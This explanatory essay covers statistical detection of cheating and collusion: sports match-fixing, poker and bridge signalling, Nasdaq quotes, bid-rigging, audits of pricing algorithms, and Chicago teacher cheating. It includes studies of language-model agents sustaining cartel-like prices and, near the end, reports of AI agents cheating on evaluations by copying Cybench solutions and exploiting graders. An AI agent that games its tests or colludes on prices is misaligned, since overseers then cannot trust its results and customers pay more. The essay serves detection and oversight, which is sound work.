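Fifty alerts for one club are much stronger evidence than a single alert. At Sportradar's 2025 rate for soccer, a club that played 250 matches would average fewer than one alert, so fifty are too many to be luck. But the alerts may not be independent. Once bettors hear that a club fixes matches, they may rush to copy any unusual bet, and analysts may become quicker to suspect fixing. The club's bad reputation therefore remains a possible explanation for the alerts.

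CAS therefore considered more than the movement of the odds. Football Legal's *The Skënderbeu case* explains that a betting report needs external evidence to meet the standard of proof, such as players' actions on the field, witness statements or what was at stake in the match. CAS found UEFA's reports thorough enough to support the conclusion that the club had been involved in fixing.

The club won a separate appeal in April 2018, when CAS set aside a decision by the Albanian football association's ethics committee. But UEFA had by then brought its own disciplinary case and excluded Skënderbeu from its competitions for ten years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2019) upheld that ban and a fine of €1 million. UEFA called the ruling further confirmation that its detection system, developed with Sportradar, was reliable. The ruling shows that judges were willing to rely on the system's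 reports in this case, but it doesn't give the system's error rate.

UEFA could exclude the club without proving which players took part, because its rules cover a club's indirect as well as direct involvement in fixing. A criminal court can't convict a player on that basis.

### What the bets left out

In January 2026 federal prosecutors in Philadelphia announced charges against 26 people over a scheme to fix college basketball games in the United States and professional games in China. They said that fixers had recruited more than 39 college players, typically offered them $10,000 to $30,000 per game, and then bet heavily against their teams, often on the first half alone. A test of final margins like Wolfers's could easily miss a first-half fix, since a team can play badly for 20 minutes and recover after half-time.

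Betting records could show who had bet, how much, and on which part of the game, but not that a particular player had agreed to play badly. A gambler might have bet the same way after hearing about an injury, and poor first halves are common without bribes. Prosecutors connected the bets with the players through messages between the defendants, including one in which a gambler assured an associate that Chinese basketball was as certain as death and taxes.

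Messages and witnesses are even more important when a fix fails. If a player takes a bribe but his teammates still beat the spread, the gambler loses the bet and the result looks normal. The betting record and the score would then make the gambler look less suspicious, even though the player agreed to cheat.

Several defendants have since pleaded guilty. *Two additional defendants plead guilty in college hoops point-shaving scandal* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reported two more pleas in October, the month a court sentenced Jalen Smith, one of the accused fixers. In November, two former players became the first athletes in the case to be sentenced, and both received jail time (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Two ex-college hoops players receive jail time*).

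## How can hidden coordination be detected?

The prosecutors in the basketball case could read the fixers' messages. Without such messages, an investigator has to infer coordination from relationships between the agents' records, because each record may look ordinary on its own. For example, it is normal for a poker player to fold a decent hand occasionally, but suspicious if he keeps doing so against the same opponent.

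### Dependence that shared information doesn't explain

Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price every day, and both can see whether the street is busy. Each independently charges the high price on 80% of busy days and 20% of quiet days. If half of all days are busy, both shops will charge the high price on 34% of days. If each instead chose the high price at random half the time, both would charge it on only 25% of days. The difference arises without any coordination, because both shops are responding to how busy the street is.

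The investigator should therefore look at busy days alone. Two choices are conditionally independent, given some information, if knowing one choice doesn't help to predict the other once that information is fixed. Here this means

P(both high | busy) = P(A high | busy) × P(B high | busy) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

Now suppose the records for 100 busy days look like this.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
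|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 76 days | 4 days |
| A charges low | 4 days | 16 days |

Each shop charged the high price on 80 days, exactly as expected, so neither record is suspicious on its own. But there were 76 days when both shops charged it. If they had chosen independently, the expected number would be 64, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the z-score is about 7.5.

The shops evidently shared something besides a view of the street. It might be an agreement, a common owner (one person running several poker bots leaves the same trace), or a supplier who sends both shops the same price list. Any legitimate influence that the investigator forgets to allow for will look like collusion.

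The test can also miss collusion. If the shops agree to charge the high price every day, neither price varies, so there is no correlation to measure. An investigator then has to ask whether each shop's price would make sense if the other were competing.

### Poker partners

Two poker players can collude without telling each other their cards. If one raises whenever the other has raised, regardless of his own cards, they can force other players out and win more pots. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, devised a test that measures how much each player's actions help or hurt everyone at the table, so it doesn't need a list of such tricks.

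The test needs an estimate of how much each player can expect to win at every point in a hand. Mazrooei and colleagues got these estimates by having a poker program play out the rest of the hand. The test attributes each change in the estimates to the player whose action caused it, or to chance if the cards caused it. The totals for a hand make up what they call a collusion table, and this is their example.

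| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table gives C's effect on A as +2, but its totals work only with +1.)

A and B both lost money because C was luckier with the cards, but they helped each other. The total impact score adds up the pair's effects on themselves and each other: −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures how much better each treats the other than they treat the third player: (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

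Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human colluders, so they created 14 poker programs, half of them strong and half weak. Each half included two partners that valued each other's winnings 90% as much as their own. Each half also included programs that always treated the player on their right, or always the player on their left, as a partner, to imitate poor players who help others by accident. Every possible trio played a million hands of a shortened form of Texas Hold'em.

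The strong partners had the highest total impact of the 91 possible pairs, at 100.6, and the weak partners had the second highest, at 38.6. The weak partners lost money overall, so a search for suspicious winners would have missed them. But two pairs of accidental colluders scored 37.5 and 34.9, too close to the weak partners' score to tell them apart given a margin of error of about 15. A pair of accidental colluders also had the highest marginal impact. An investigator might separate accidental colluders from real partners by checking whether a player favours one particular person or whoever sits in a certain seat.

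The colluding partners still stood out when Mazrooei and colleagues used only 100,000 hands per trio, and they note that professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year. That comparison is too optimistic, because each pair's score was averaged over games with 12 different third players, so the partners had played 1.2 million hands together. Real partners could easily play fewer hands together. The researchers present the scores as a way to decide whom to investigate, not as proof.

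### Vertical and horizontal cards

Bridge is played by two pairs. Partners can't see each other's cards and may exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play. In 2015 Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, then ranked first and second in the world, were accused of also communicating through the way they placed cards on the table.

Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, had watched videos of Fantoni and Nunes at the 2014 European championships. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) describes her method. Watching the match against Russia, she suspected that placing the first card of a hand vertically or horizontally had a meaning. After three more matches, she came to think that a player used a vertical card to tell the partner that he also held an ace, king or queen in that suit. She then checked this on other matches,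 including two that she had not used to form the idea.

Nicholas Hammond, an expert for the European Bridge League, later classified 112 opening cards from all 13 matches.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Player held another high card in the suit | 42 | 3 |
| Player did not | 5 | 62 |

Hammond estimated that if the position of the card had nothing to do with the player's hand, the chance of such a close fit was about 1 in 675 quintillion. However, his data included the matches in which Mevius had found the pattern. Miguel Angel Canela, an expert for the players, illustrated the danger of this with a rival code that also fitted the data. In his version, a card was vertical if the suit contained an ace and a four, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or if Nunes was leading his only card in the suit.

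A real code should also work on deals outside the set used to find it. In the seven matches that Mevius had not studied, all 27 vertical cards came from suits with another high card, and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. There are about 48 quadrillion ways to choose which 27 of 59 cards are vertical, and only one matches the hands perfectly. In 20 further deals from a 2013 world championship, the code failed once.

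The league banned both men for five years and barred them for life from playing as partners in its events. In January 2018 the court overturned the decision by a majority. It asked whether the league had proved the particular code it alleged, to the standard of comfortable satisfaction that it also applies to match-fixing, and it gave several reasons for doubt:

- Some cards lay diagonally, which would have confused the partner.
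- Eight of the 112 cards gave the wrong message.
- A bridge expert for the players said that the code could not be applied in 21 hands, and that in five others the pair had played as if they lacked the information. The league's bridge expert had reviewed only eight to ten hands.
- The league's own statisticians conceded that they might know only part of the code.

These are good reasons to doubt that the league had described the code completely, but much weaker reasons to doubt that the cards carried information, since a signal that is right 93% of the time is still very useful. The majority also objected that Hammond had left out diagonal cards in some calculations, which it thought could only raise the match rate. But leaving out cards because of their angle can't create a link between angle and hand where none exists. At least 15 cards lay between 20 and 70 degrees. Even if all 15 were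 among the 59 fresh deals and all counted as failures, the code would still have matched 44 of the 59, 3.8 standard deviations above chance.

The majority's argument about the partner was stronger. A violation required the players to have arranged a method of communication and used it to exchange information, and testing the card's position only provides evidence about the sender. To show that the partner was reading the signal, the league could have compared his play after vertical and horizontal cards in hands that otherwise looked the same to him. The Court of Arbitration for Sport added that its decision did not mean the players were innocent.

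### Prices that nobody quoted

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as ⅛ or ⅜, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. Without odd eighths, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. Someone who buys and later sells 1,000 shares at that spread pays $125 more than at a spread of one eighth.

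The dealers are like the shops that charge the high price every day. Their quotes hardly vary in this respect, so the evidence is that they don't make quotes that a dealer who wanted more business would have had reason to make.

One innocent explanation for the missing quotes is that traders like round numbers because they make bargaining quicker. Christie and Schultz found that neither this preference, trading activity nor other known influences on spreads could explain the pattern, but they stressed that they had no conclusive proof of collusion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). An executive of the association that ran Nasdaq called the study slanderous.

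Other economists defended the innocent explanations. Bristow and Field, in *Collusion, Custom, or Negotiation Costs?*, showed that people often round prices in takeovers and new share issues, where there is no spread to protect. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer even if another is quoting a better price, so dealers gain little by improving their quotes.

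Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American stock exchange. If these stocks had wide spreads because they were expensive to trade, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move. Spreads fell immediately and sharply for stocks that had lacked odd-eighth quotes, but not for the others. This counts against explanations based on the stocks themselves, but it doesn't rule out preference trading, which may also have ended when the stocks left Nasdaq. Barclay was a paid consultant to investors who were suing the dealers, though the design of the test is sound.

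The strongest evidence came from how dealers treated one another. In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice accused 24 firms of following and enforcing a convention against quoting odd eighths on stocks with wide spreads. A dealer who broke it might be told "You're spoiling it for everybody", the department said. Dealers also traded in odd eighths with each other while refusing to quote them publicly, which is hard to explain as a preference for round numbers.

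If dealers feared such pressure, they should have used odd prices more often when they could quote anonymously. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) examined this using electronic networks that allowed such quotes, and concluded that more anonymity would improve price competition.

The firms settled without admitting anything. The settlement required them to record and listen to a sample of their traders' phone calls, and under its terms, parallel conduct alone could not establish a violation.

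### Bids that keep their distance

In a public-works auction, the lowest bid usually wins, so a cartel can choose the winner in advance and have the other members bid higher. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2022) reports that strangely few losing bids in Japanese auctions were close to the winning one.

Honest competitors wouldn't leave such a gap. Suppose a firm bids $100,000 and has a 30% chance of winning. Because close bids are so rare, raising the bid to $101,000 would reduce that chance only to 29.9%. The firm's expected revenue would rise from $30,000 to about $30,200, and its expected costs would fall slightly because it would be less likely to do the work. The higher bid is therefore more profitable whatever the firm's costs are, so a firm trying to maximise its profit on that auction would have bid more.

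This rules out the usual innocent explanation, that firms bid differently because they have different costs, but firms may still be misjudging their chances of winning. A cartel that knows about the test can also fill the gap by telling the losers to bid only slightly more than the winner.

The same economists also tested whether firms were taking turns to win. Competing firms can also alternate wins, because a firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one. The economists compared firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, luck largely decides close contests, so both groups should have won about the same amount of work recently. If the narrow losers have consistently won more, the firms are probably arranging whose turn it is.

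### Auditing a pricing algorithm

Two pricing algorithms can keep prices high even if their owners have never spoken. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators check each seller's record for regret, the extra profit the seller would have made by charging something else while everyone else behaved as they did. A cartel member should have high regret, because a small price cut would have attracted many of its rivals' customers. The test uses calibrated regret, which is calculated separately for each price the seller charged, so good pricing on some days can't offset overcharging on others.

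Suppose an algorithm usually charges $10 and sells 40 units a day. Nobody can observe what it would have sold at $8 on those days, so it tries $8 on a randomly chosen 5% of days and then sells an average of 60 units a day.

| Cost per unit | Daily profit at $10 | Daily profit at $8 | Regret from charging $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $320 | $360 | $40 |
| $4 | $240 | $240 | None |
| $6 | $160 | $120 | None |

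The auditor needs the prices, the sales and the algorithm's probability of choosing each price. Over a hundred days, the algorithm would charge $8 on only about five, so an honest seller may fail to pass because it has too little data.

The regulator also needs to know something about sellers' costs. The test passes any seller whose regret is low at some plausible cost. If the true cost is $2 but the regulator can't rule out $4, the seller in the example will pass while overcharging. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), found in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about costs may be unable to detect prices above the competitive level. The bid-rigging screen avoids this problem because it looks for bids so low that a selfish bidder would have raised them whatever its costs.

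The follow-up also makes the audit easier to pass honestly by dropping the original requirement that an algorithm give every possible price some chance of being chosen. That requirement forced the algorithm to try prices even when there was good reason to think they were bad.

If its costs are what the auditor assumed, a seller that passes has done about as well as it could against its rivals' actual behaviour. The sellers may still have communicated. A seller can also fail without having communicated, because a badly designed algorithm that overcharges on its own will have high regret.

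### What happens after a price cut?

A cartel member can make a quick profit by undercutting the others, so a cartel lasts only if their response makes cheating unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested AI agents for such a response. They copied a running simulated market and forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period. Both versions used the same random numbers, so a difference in the rival's behaviour would generally be due to the cheating. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy's next period but still 1.81 in the original.

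Even a seller that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so Tran and Yu looked for larger responses.

Tran and Yu also studied a market in which several traders privately know what an asset is worth. Large orders move the price against all of them, so they earn more together if each trades cautiously. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by trial and error against copies of itself. In one version of the market, the traders made about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But when one trader was forced to take a larger share, the other didn't react, and the model traded the same way when it had no competitors. It had learned to order exactly the number that its instructions gave as the asset's value, so the high profit didn't come from cooperation.

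Language models that had no training in the market also didn't punish cheating. Tran and Yu ran 24 tests in which such traders could see each other's orders, and none showed a significant response to cheating. When the traders could send messages, one model mostly proposed acting together, but it never made threats or responded when another trader cheated. An investigator who read only the messages would have wrongly suspected a cartel.

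The clearest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-0.6B that set prices. One trained against a rival that always copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. Tran and Yu then paired each version with a copy of itself. The table shows their main example for each version.

| | Trained against a copying rival | Trained against an undercutting rival |
|---|---|---|
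| Usual price | Twice cost | Twice cost |
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| How much of a 10% price cut the other copy follows | None | All |
| Effect of the cut on the cutter's profit, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Prices and profits are practically identical in the two pairs, but a model that undercut its partner would gain in the first pair and lose in the second. The model trained against a copying rival had learned not to undercut, but had never learned to respond to undercutting. The other model did punish undercutting, though not reliably. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

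The larger model GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. It matched price cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. So neither high joint profits nor punishment implies the other.

Neither implies an agreement. The copies that matched each other's price cuts had no deal, and each only repeated its rival's last price. Competition law generally targets agreements between people, so it may not cover these copies even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

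Tran and Yu forced agents to cheat for only one period at a time, so their test could miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. A regulator also can't copy a real market and would have to build a replica, in which the agents might behave differently.

### Copies of the same model

The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B had trained against different rivals, yet both ended up charging exactly twice their cost, probably because it is a round number. If two competing shops each used one, their prices would match day after day, and an investigator might easily conclude that the shops were in contact.

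When two people make similar choices, an investigator can try to list what they have both seen. Two agents built on the same model also share their training, which can lead them to pick the same numbers, interpret ambiguous news the same way and make the same mistakes. Their choices can therefore remain correlated even after the investigator accounts for the information available that day. This correlation requires no contact between the agents, unlike the cheating that some AI agents copy after seeing a teammate do it.

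An investigator could give another copy of the model the same public information, without any contact with the suspects. If the copy makes the same choices as the suspects, common training is enough to explain why their choices match. To look for hidden communication, the investigator could change something that only one agent can see and check whether the other agent's choices change before it could have legitimately learned of the difference.

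The distinction affects what a regulator should do. Blocking messages between two sellers won't lower prices if both would have chosen the same high price anyway. Requiring them to use different models might. Tran and Yu cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when they differed from one another. But different models may have learned from much of the same text, so this requirement doesn't guarantee that the sellers will behave independently.

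## How is a detector checked when few cheaters are ever confirmed?

Measuring how often a detector is right requires comparing its flags with cases where the truth is known, and there may be hardly any. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on the main test in about 200 Chicago classrooms a year. They knew of only one occasion in the previous decade when the city had disciplined anyone for it.

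### What a 95% score can hide

Confirmed cheats are an unusual sample of cheats because they include only those who were caught. Ahern's test of trading measures had this problem because it relied on trades that the authorities had noticed. If an earlier method caught people with very large gains, a new detector that flags large gains will identify nearly all of them, but it may still miss everyone who was more careful.

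Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 of 100 confirmed cheats and 95 of 100 agents known to be honest. The table shows the results of applying it to 10,000 agents, 1% of whom cheat.

| | Cheats flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 95% |
| All 10,000 agents | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| All 10,000, if the detector catches only 40% of cheats | 40 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 7% |

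The fall from 95% to 16% comes from the base rate alone. The last row adds the effect of cheaters who are harder to spot than the confirmed ones.

Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents cheat and investigators have confirmed five of them. A perfect detector would flag exactly those 50, but anyone who assumed that the 995 unconfirmed agents were honest would count 45 of the flags as wrong.

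Even a sound accuracy figure can go out of date, because cheaters adapt once they know about a detector. A teacher who hears that investigators look for blocks of identical answers can change scattered answers instead.

### Better evidence than old cases

Independent confirmation comes from evidence that the detector didn't use, such as the text messages that Japanese police found on sumo wrestlers' phones. Such evidence can be very strong about an individual, but it tends to expose people who were careless enough to leave it.

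Researchers can also plant cases, as Mazrooei and colleagues did when they built colluding poker programs. They then know about every cheat and can measure the detector's power directly, but only against the kinds of cheating they have thought of. (People who test AI agents can plant an opportunity instead, by setting a task that nobody can complete honestly.)

A natural experiment, such as the 2002 deadline for reporting stock-option grants, changes the opportunity or incentive to cheat for reasons unrelated to the detector. It can show that a detector responds to cheating across a whole group, but not which members cheated. Testing predictions on new data, as was done with the alleged bridge code on fresh deals, protects against patterns that an investigator found by searching. However, an innocent habit may also continue in new data.

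A more direct check is to retest people under supervision, where they have no opportunity to cheat, and see whether their advantage disappears. This works only when people can repeat the performance, so it can be used for a student's reading test but not for a trader's bet on a particular takeover.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* combined most of these methods. It used the answers of Chicago students in grades three to seven on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years. The test had one reading section and three mathematics sections. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. Staff could also cheat easily, because they erased stray pencil marks from the answer sheets before handing them in.

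If a teacher corrects students' answers, their scores should jump that year and then rise little or even fall the next, because they haven't learned anything extra. The researchers measured this with

score = g₁² + (1 − g₂)²,

where g₁ is the class's rank for gains this year, from 0 to 1, and g₂ is the same students' rank for gains the year after. A class at 0.98 and then 0.05 scores 1.86 out of a possible 2. A class with a good teacher might go from 0.98 to 0.50 and score only 1.21.

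They also predicted each student's answers from the student's other scores and background, and looked for four oddities:

- an improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- similarity concentrated in a few questions
- students who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Some suspicious answer patterns could have innocent causes. A class that had spent months on fractions might give similar answers to every question about fractions. But in the suspect classes, the questions with the most similar answers were no more likely than usual to test the same skill.

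Odd answers and vanishing gains were almost unrelated in most classes, but vanishing gains were far more common among the classes with the strangest answers. The researchers attributed the excess to cheating. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 strangest classes would normally have such gains and 200 do, about 150 probably cheated. They estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any one section, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four. These estimates assume that the weak relationship seen in ordinary classes would also hold in honest classes with very strange answers. Nobody can check this directly, because most of the cheats are among the classes with very strange answers.

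When the researchers shuffled students into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. This suggests that the method doesn't flag cheating by chance, but it could still mistake innocent similarities among real classmates for cheating, because shuffling removes those similarities too.

They then simulated cheating by altering answers themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught only 4% of cases. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it caught between 50% and 60%, but only 34% if they scattered the changes. They also simulated good teaching by raising scores just as much, but mostly on easier questions and with some of the gain lasting. The method flagged only 2% of those classes. It was therefore at least 25 times as likely to flag a class where half the students had six consecutive answers corrected as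 a well-taught class with the same gains.

Other results were also consistent with cheating. A class that appeared to cheat on one section was about ten times as likely to look suspicious on another, though a lasting peculiarity of the class might also cause that. After the city introduced probation and stopped promoting some students who failed, suspected cheating increased in weak classes but not significantly in strong ones. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the rate by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Weak schools may also have drilled their students harder, and gains from drilling can fade, but drilling doesn't explain the strange answers as easily as cheating does.

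### The supervised retest

In 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for retesting. The 2003 scores didn't exist yet, so they picked suspect classes using only the 2002 answers and score gains. Three to four weeks after the ordinary test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets.

Honest classes might also do worse on a retest. Staff told students the retest didn't count, so they might not try as hard, and unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers therefore included two control groups, one with large gains but normal answers and one chosen at random. A typical student gains about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

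| Group | Classes | Reading: gain before retest | Reading: change on retest | Mathematics: gain before retest | Mathematics: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Strange answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested | Not retested |
| Normal answers, large gains | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
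| Random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

In reading, the most suspicious classes did 16.7 points worse on the retest than the control classes with large gains. The suspicious classes had earlier gained 8.2 points more, but this accounts for only about 2 points of the difference, because the researchers estimated that each extra point gained earlier predicted a loss of about a fifth of a point. In mathematics, the two groups had made similar gains, but the suspicious classes still did 7.4 points worse. This difference was smaller partly because classes suspected of cheating on one mathematics section had to retake all three.

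These results are strong evidence that most of the flags were right, but much weaker evidence about how many cheats the method missed. If 5% of classes cheated, the random group would contain only about one cheating class. The algorithm would not have flagged any of the four classes named in tips, yet their reading scores fell by more than those of either control group. Four classes are too few for a firm conclusion, but the method also missed many of the planted cases.

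The retest also showed which signs best predicted a fall in scores. Identical blocks of answers were a poor predictor, even though they look like strong evidence of cheating. Classes that ranked in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than others, compared with about 3 for identical blocks. Jacob and Levitt warn that the retested classes were a highly selected group, so the weights on each sign that work best for them may not suit the whole city.

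The city investigated 29 classes with especially large declines, examining erasures and visiting schools. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that the city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. According to Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, preliminary results for 2003 suggested that cheating had declined. Teachers may have been deterred, or some may have switched to methods that the algorithm couldn't detect, such as giving students extra time.

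### Which deaths count as suspicious?

In Chicago a computer applied the same rules to every class. When people decide which events are suspicious, knowing whom they suspect can change how many they count. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), written for the Royal Statistical Society, gives advice on cases where a hospital suspects a nurse or doctor of killing patients. In such cases it is often unclear whether anyone was murdered.

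In one example, a ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and deaths rise from 100 to 200 after a new nurse arrives. The nurse is innocent, and deaths may have risen because the ward started taking sicker patients. Impartial reviewers would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, so suspicious deaths would double from 10 to 20. Reviewers who know about the nurse might call 5% of the earlier deaths suspicious and 15% of the later ones, a sixfold increase from 5 to 30. The z-score for the change in suspicious deaths per patient would then be about 4.3 instead of 1.8.

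Even honest reviewers may treat similar deaths differently. When they are unsure about a death on the suspect's shift, they may include it for fear of missing a victim, but they may leave out a similar death on another nurse's shift for fear of accusing someone innocent.

Green and colleagues therefore recommend blind review. A lead investigator knows the whole case, but the pathologists don't learn whether the suspect had access to a patient until they have recorded their conclusions about the death. They will still make mistakes, but knowing about the suspect can't bias those mistakes in one direction. Some American pathologists object that they need the full context to judge a death. Green and colleagues reply that the court will consider that context itself, so it would count twice if the pathologist had already used it.

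Blind review would bring the counts in the example back to 10 and 20, but it wouldn't reveal that the patients were sicker. To find that out, investigators need experts who are independent of the hospital, because its managers may find it easier to blame a nurse than their own staffing decisions. In another example, the timing of shifts matters because a nurse works mostly in the mornings, when more patients die. The p-value for the nurse's effect is 0.017 if the analyst ignores this and 0.378 after allowing for it. If biased reviewers then add two deaths to the nurse's shifts and remove two from the others, the p-value falls to 0.031.

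The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was convicted of murdering patients in 2003, after a court heard that the odds of so many deaths on her shifts were 1 in 342 million. A criminologist had calculated this figure by multiplying p-values from three hospitals. That is a serious error, because the product shrinks with every hospital even if nothing unusual happened. A nurse with a p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would get odds of about one in a million. Statisticians later argued that the true probability might be as high as 1 in 25. A conscientious nurse may also notice deaths sooner, so more of them are recorded during her shifts. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

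Critics have raised similar doubts about the case of Lucy Letby, an English nurse serving whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The doctor and journalist Phil Hammond claims that a table of staff on duty left out at least 35 deaths or collapses, according to The Justice Gap. The prosecution also relied on medical evidence, and the convictions stand. The Criminal Cases Review Commission is reviewing them and in July 2026 directed the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the original inquiry, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*.

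### What should a flag lead to?

How much evidence an investigator needs depends on what they plan to do. A response that does harm H if the agent is honest and good B if the agent is cheating is worthwhile when the probability of cheating exceeds H/(H + B). The ratios below are invented.

| Response | Harm if honest, relative to benefit if cheating | Probability of cheating needed |
|---|---|---|
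| Closer observation | 1/20 | 5% |
| Supervised retest | 1/9 | 10% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 90% |
| Prosecution | 99 | 99% |

With these ratios, the detector whose flags were correct 16% of the time would justify a retest but not exclusion. Suppose 90% of cheats and 5% of honest agents fail the retest, independently of the first result. About 86 of the 95 flagged cheats and 25 of the 495 flagged honest agents would fail, so 78% of those who failed would be cheats. That would be a good reason to look for further evidence, but still not enough to exclude them.

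The ratios differ between activities. A hospital may have to move a nurse away from patients on evidence that wouldn't justify closing a poker account, because patients could die while it waits. Exclusion from a sport can end a career, which is one reason sports tribunals require more than a balance of probabilities. In a criminal case, an unusual number of deaths should lead to a search for other evidence. Doctors noticed a high death rate among the patients of the English physician Harold Shipman, but police didn't have enough evidence to charge him until they learned of altered wills. They also found that he had falsified medical records, and a court convicted him of 15 murders in 2000.

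Even mild responses have drawbacks. Closer observation can produce the same bias as the review of hospital deaths if investigators record oddities only in people they already suspect. In Chicago, some principals and parents refused the retests. Retesting some classes at random makes a retest less of an accusation, and if there are enough of these classes, their results also give an estimate of how much cheating the detector misses.

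Secrecy makes a detector harder to evade, since a teacher who knew Jacob and Levitt's formulas could scatter the altered answers and keep the gains modest. But an accused teacher can't challenge a score without knowing how the investigators calculated it, and an outside expert can't check whether they overlooked an innocent explanation. Green and colleagues note that experts in British courts must give the other side the calculations behind their evidence, and say that this applies to software too. A school system could keep its screening formula secret if it used the formula only to choose classes for retesting, and based any accusation on the retest and other evidence that the teacher can examine. The retest doesn't have to be secret, because knowing that supervisors will guard the answer sheets doesn't help a teacher change them.

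## Can an AI agent's test results show that it cheated?

The Chicago teachers who cheated altered answer sheets after the test, but an AI agent can sometimes reach the correct answers, or the program that marks its work, while it is still taking the test. Developers test agents by giving them a job on a computer, such as repairing faulty software, and letting them run commands, write files and sometimes browse the web. A program then marks the result, often by running unit tests, which check that code gives the right output for particular inputs. An agent can pass these checks without doing the job.

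CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs in 2025 and found agents cheating in two ways. Some found solutions they were not meant to have. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag, OpenAI's models GPT-5 and o3 took flags from walkthroughs posted online. Other agents exploited the scoring. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to take a server offline, but it flooded the server with data instead, and the marking program accepted that.

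An agent can get an invalid score without breaking a rule. CAISI acknowledges that its instructions did not tell models to avoid looking up Cybench solutions. It still calls passes obtained that way cheating, because the measurement depends on whether the agent solved the task as the evaluator intended. Judging whether the agent can be trusted also requires knowing what it had been told.

### Nineteen passes out of 23

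In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench puzzles and access to the web. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19. Nobody could have learned from these scores that 11 of Opus 4.8's passes, eight of Opus 4.7's and four of GPT-5.5's involved shortcuts such as looked-up solutions. The researchers found the shortcuts by auditing the logs.

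An investigator can compare a chess player's surprising result with the player's rating, but a new AI agent has no comparable baseline. It has no record of its own, and its predecessor's record belongs to a different agent. A developer may replace a model within months with a far better one, so honest progress can also cause a sudden jump in scores.

Evaluators can close a loophole and run the test again, much as Chicago retested classes under supervision. CAISI cites a case in which the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many test questions and answers, and models' performance fell by about 15%. Cheating may not account for all of that drop, because the site also holds material that an honest agent could use.

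### A test that no honest agent can pass

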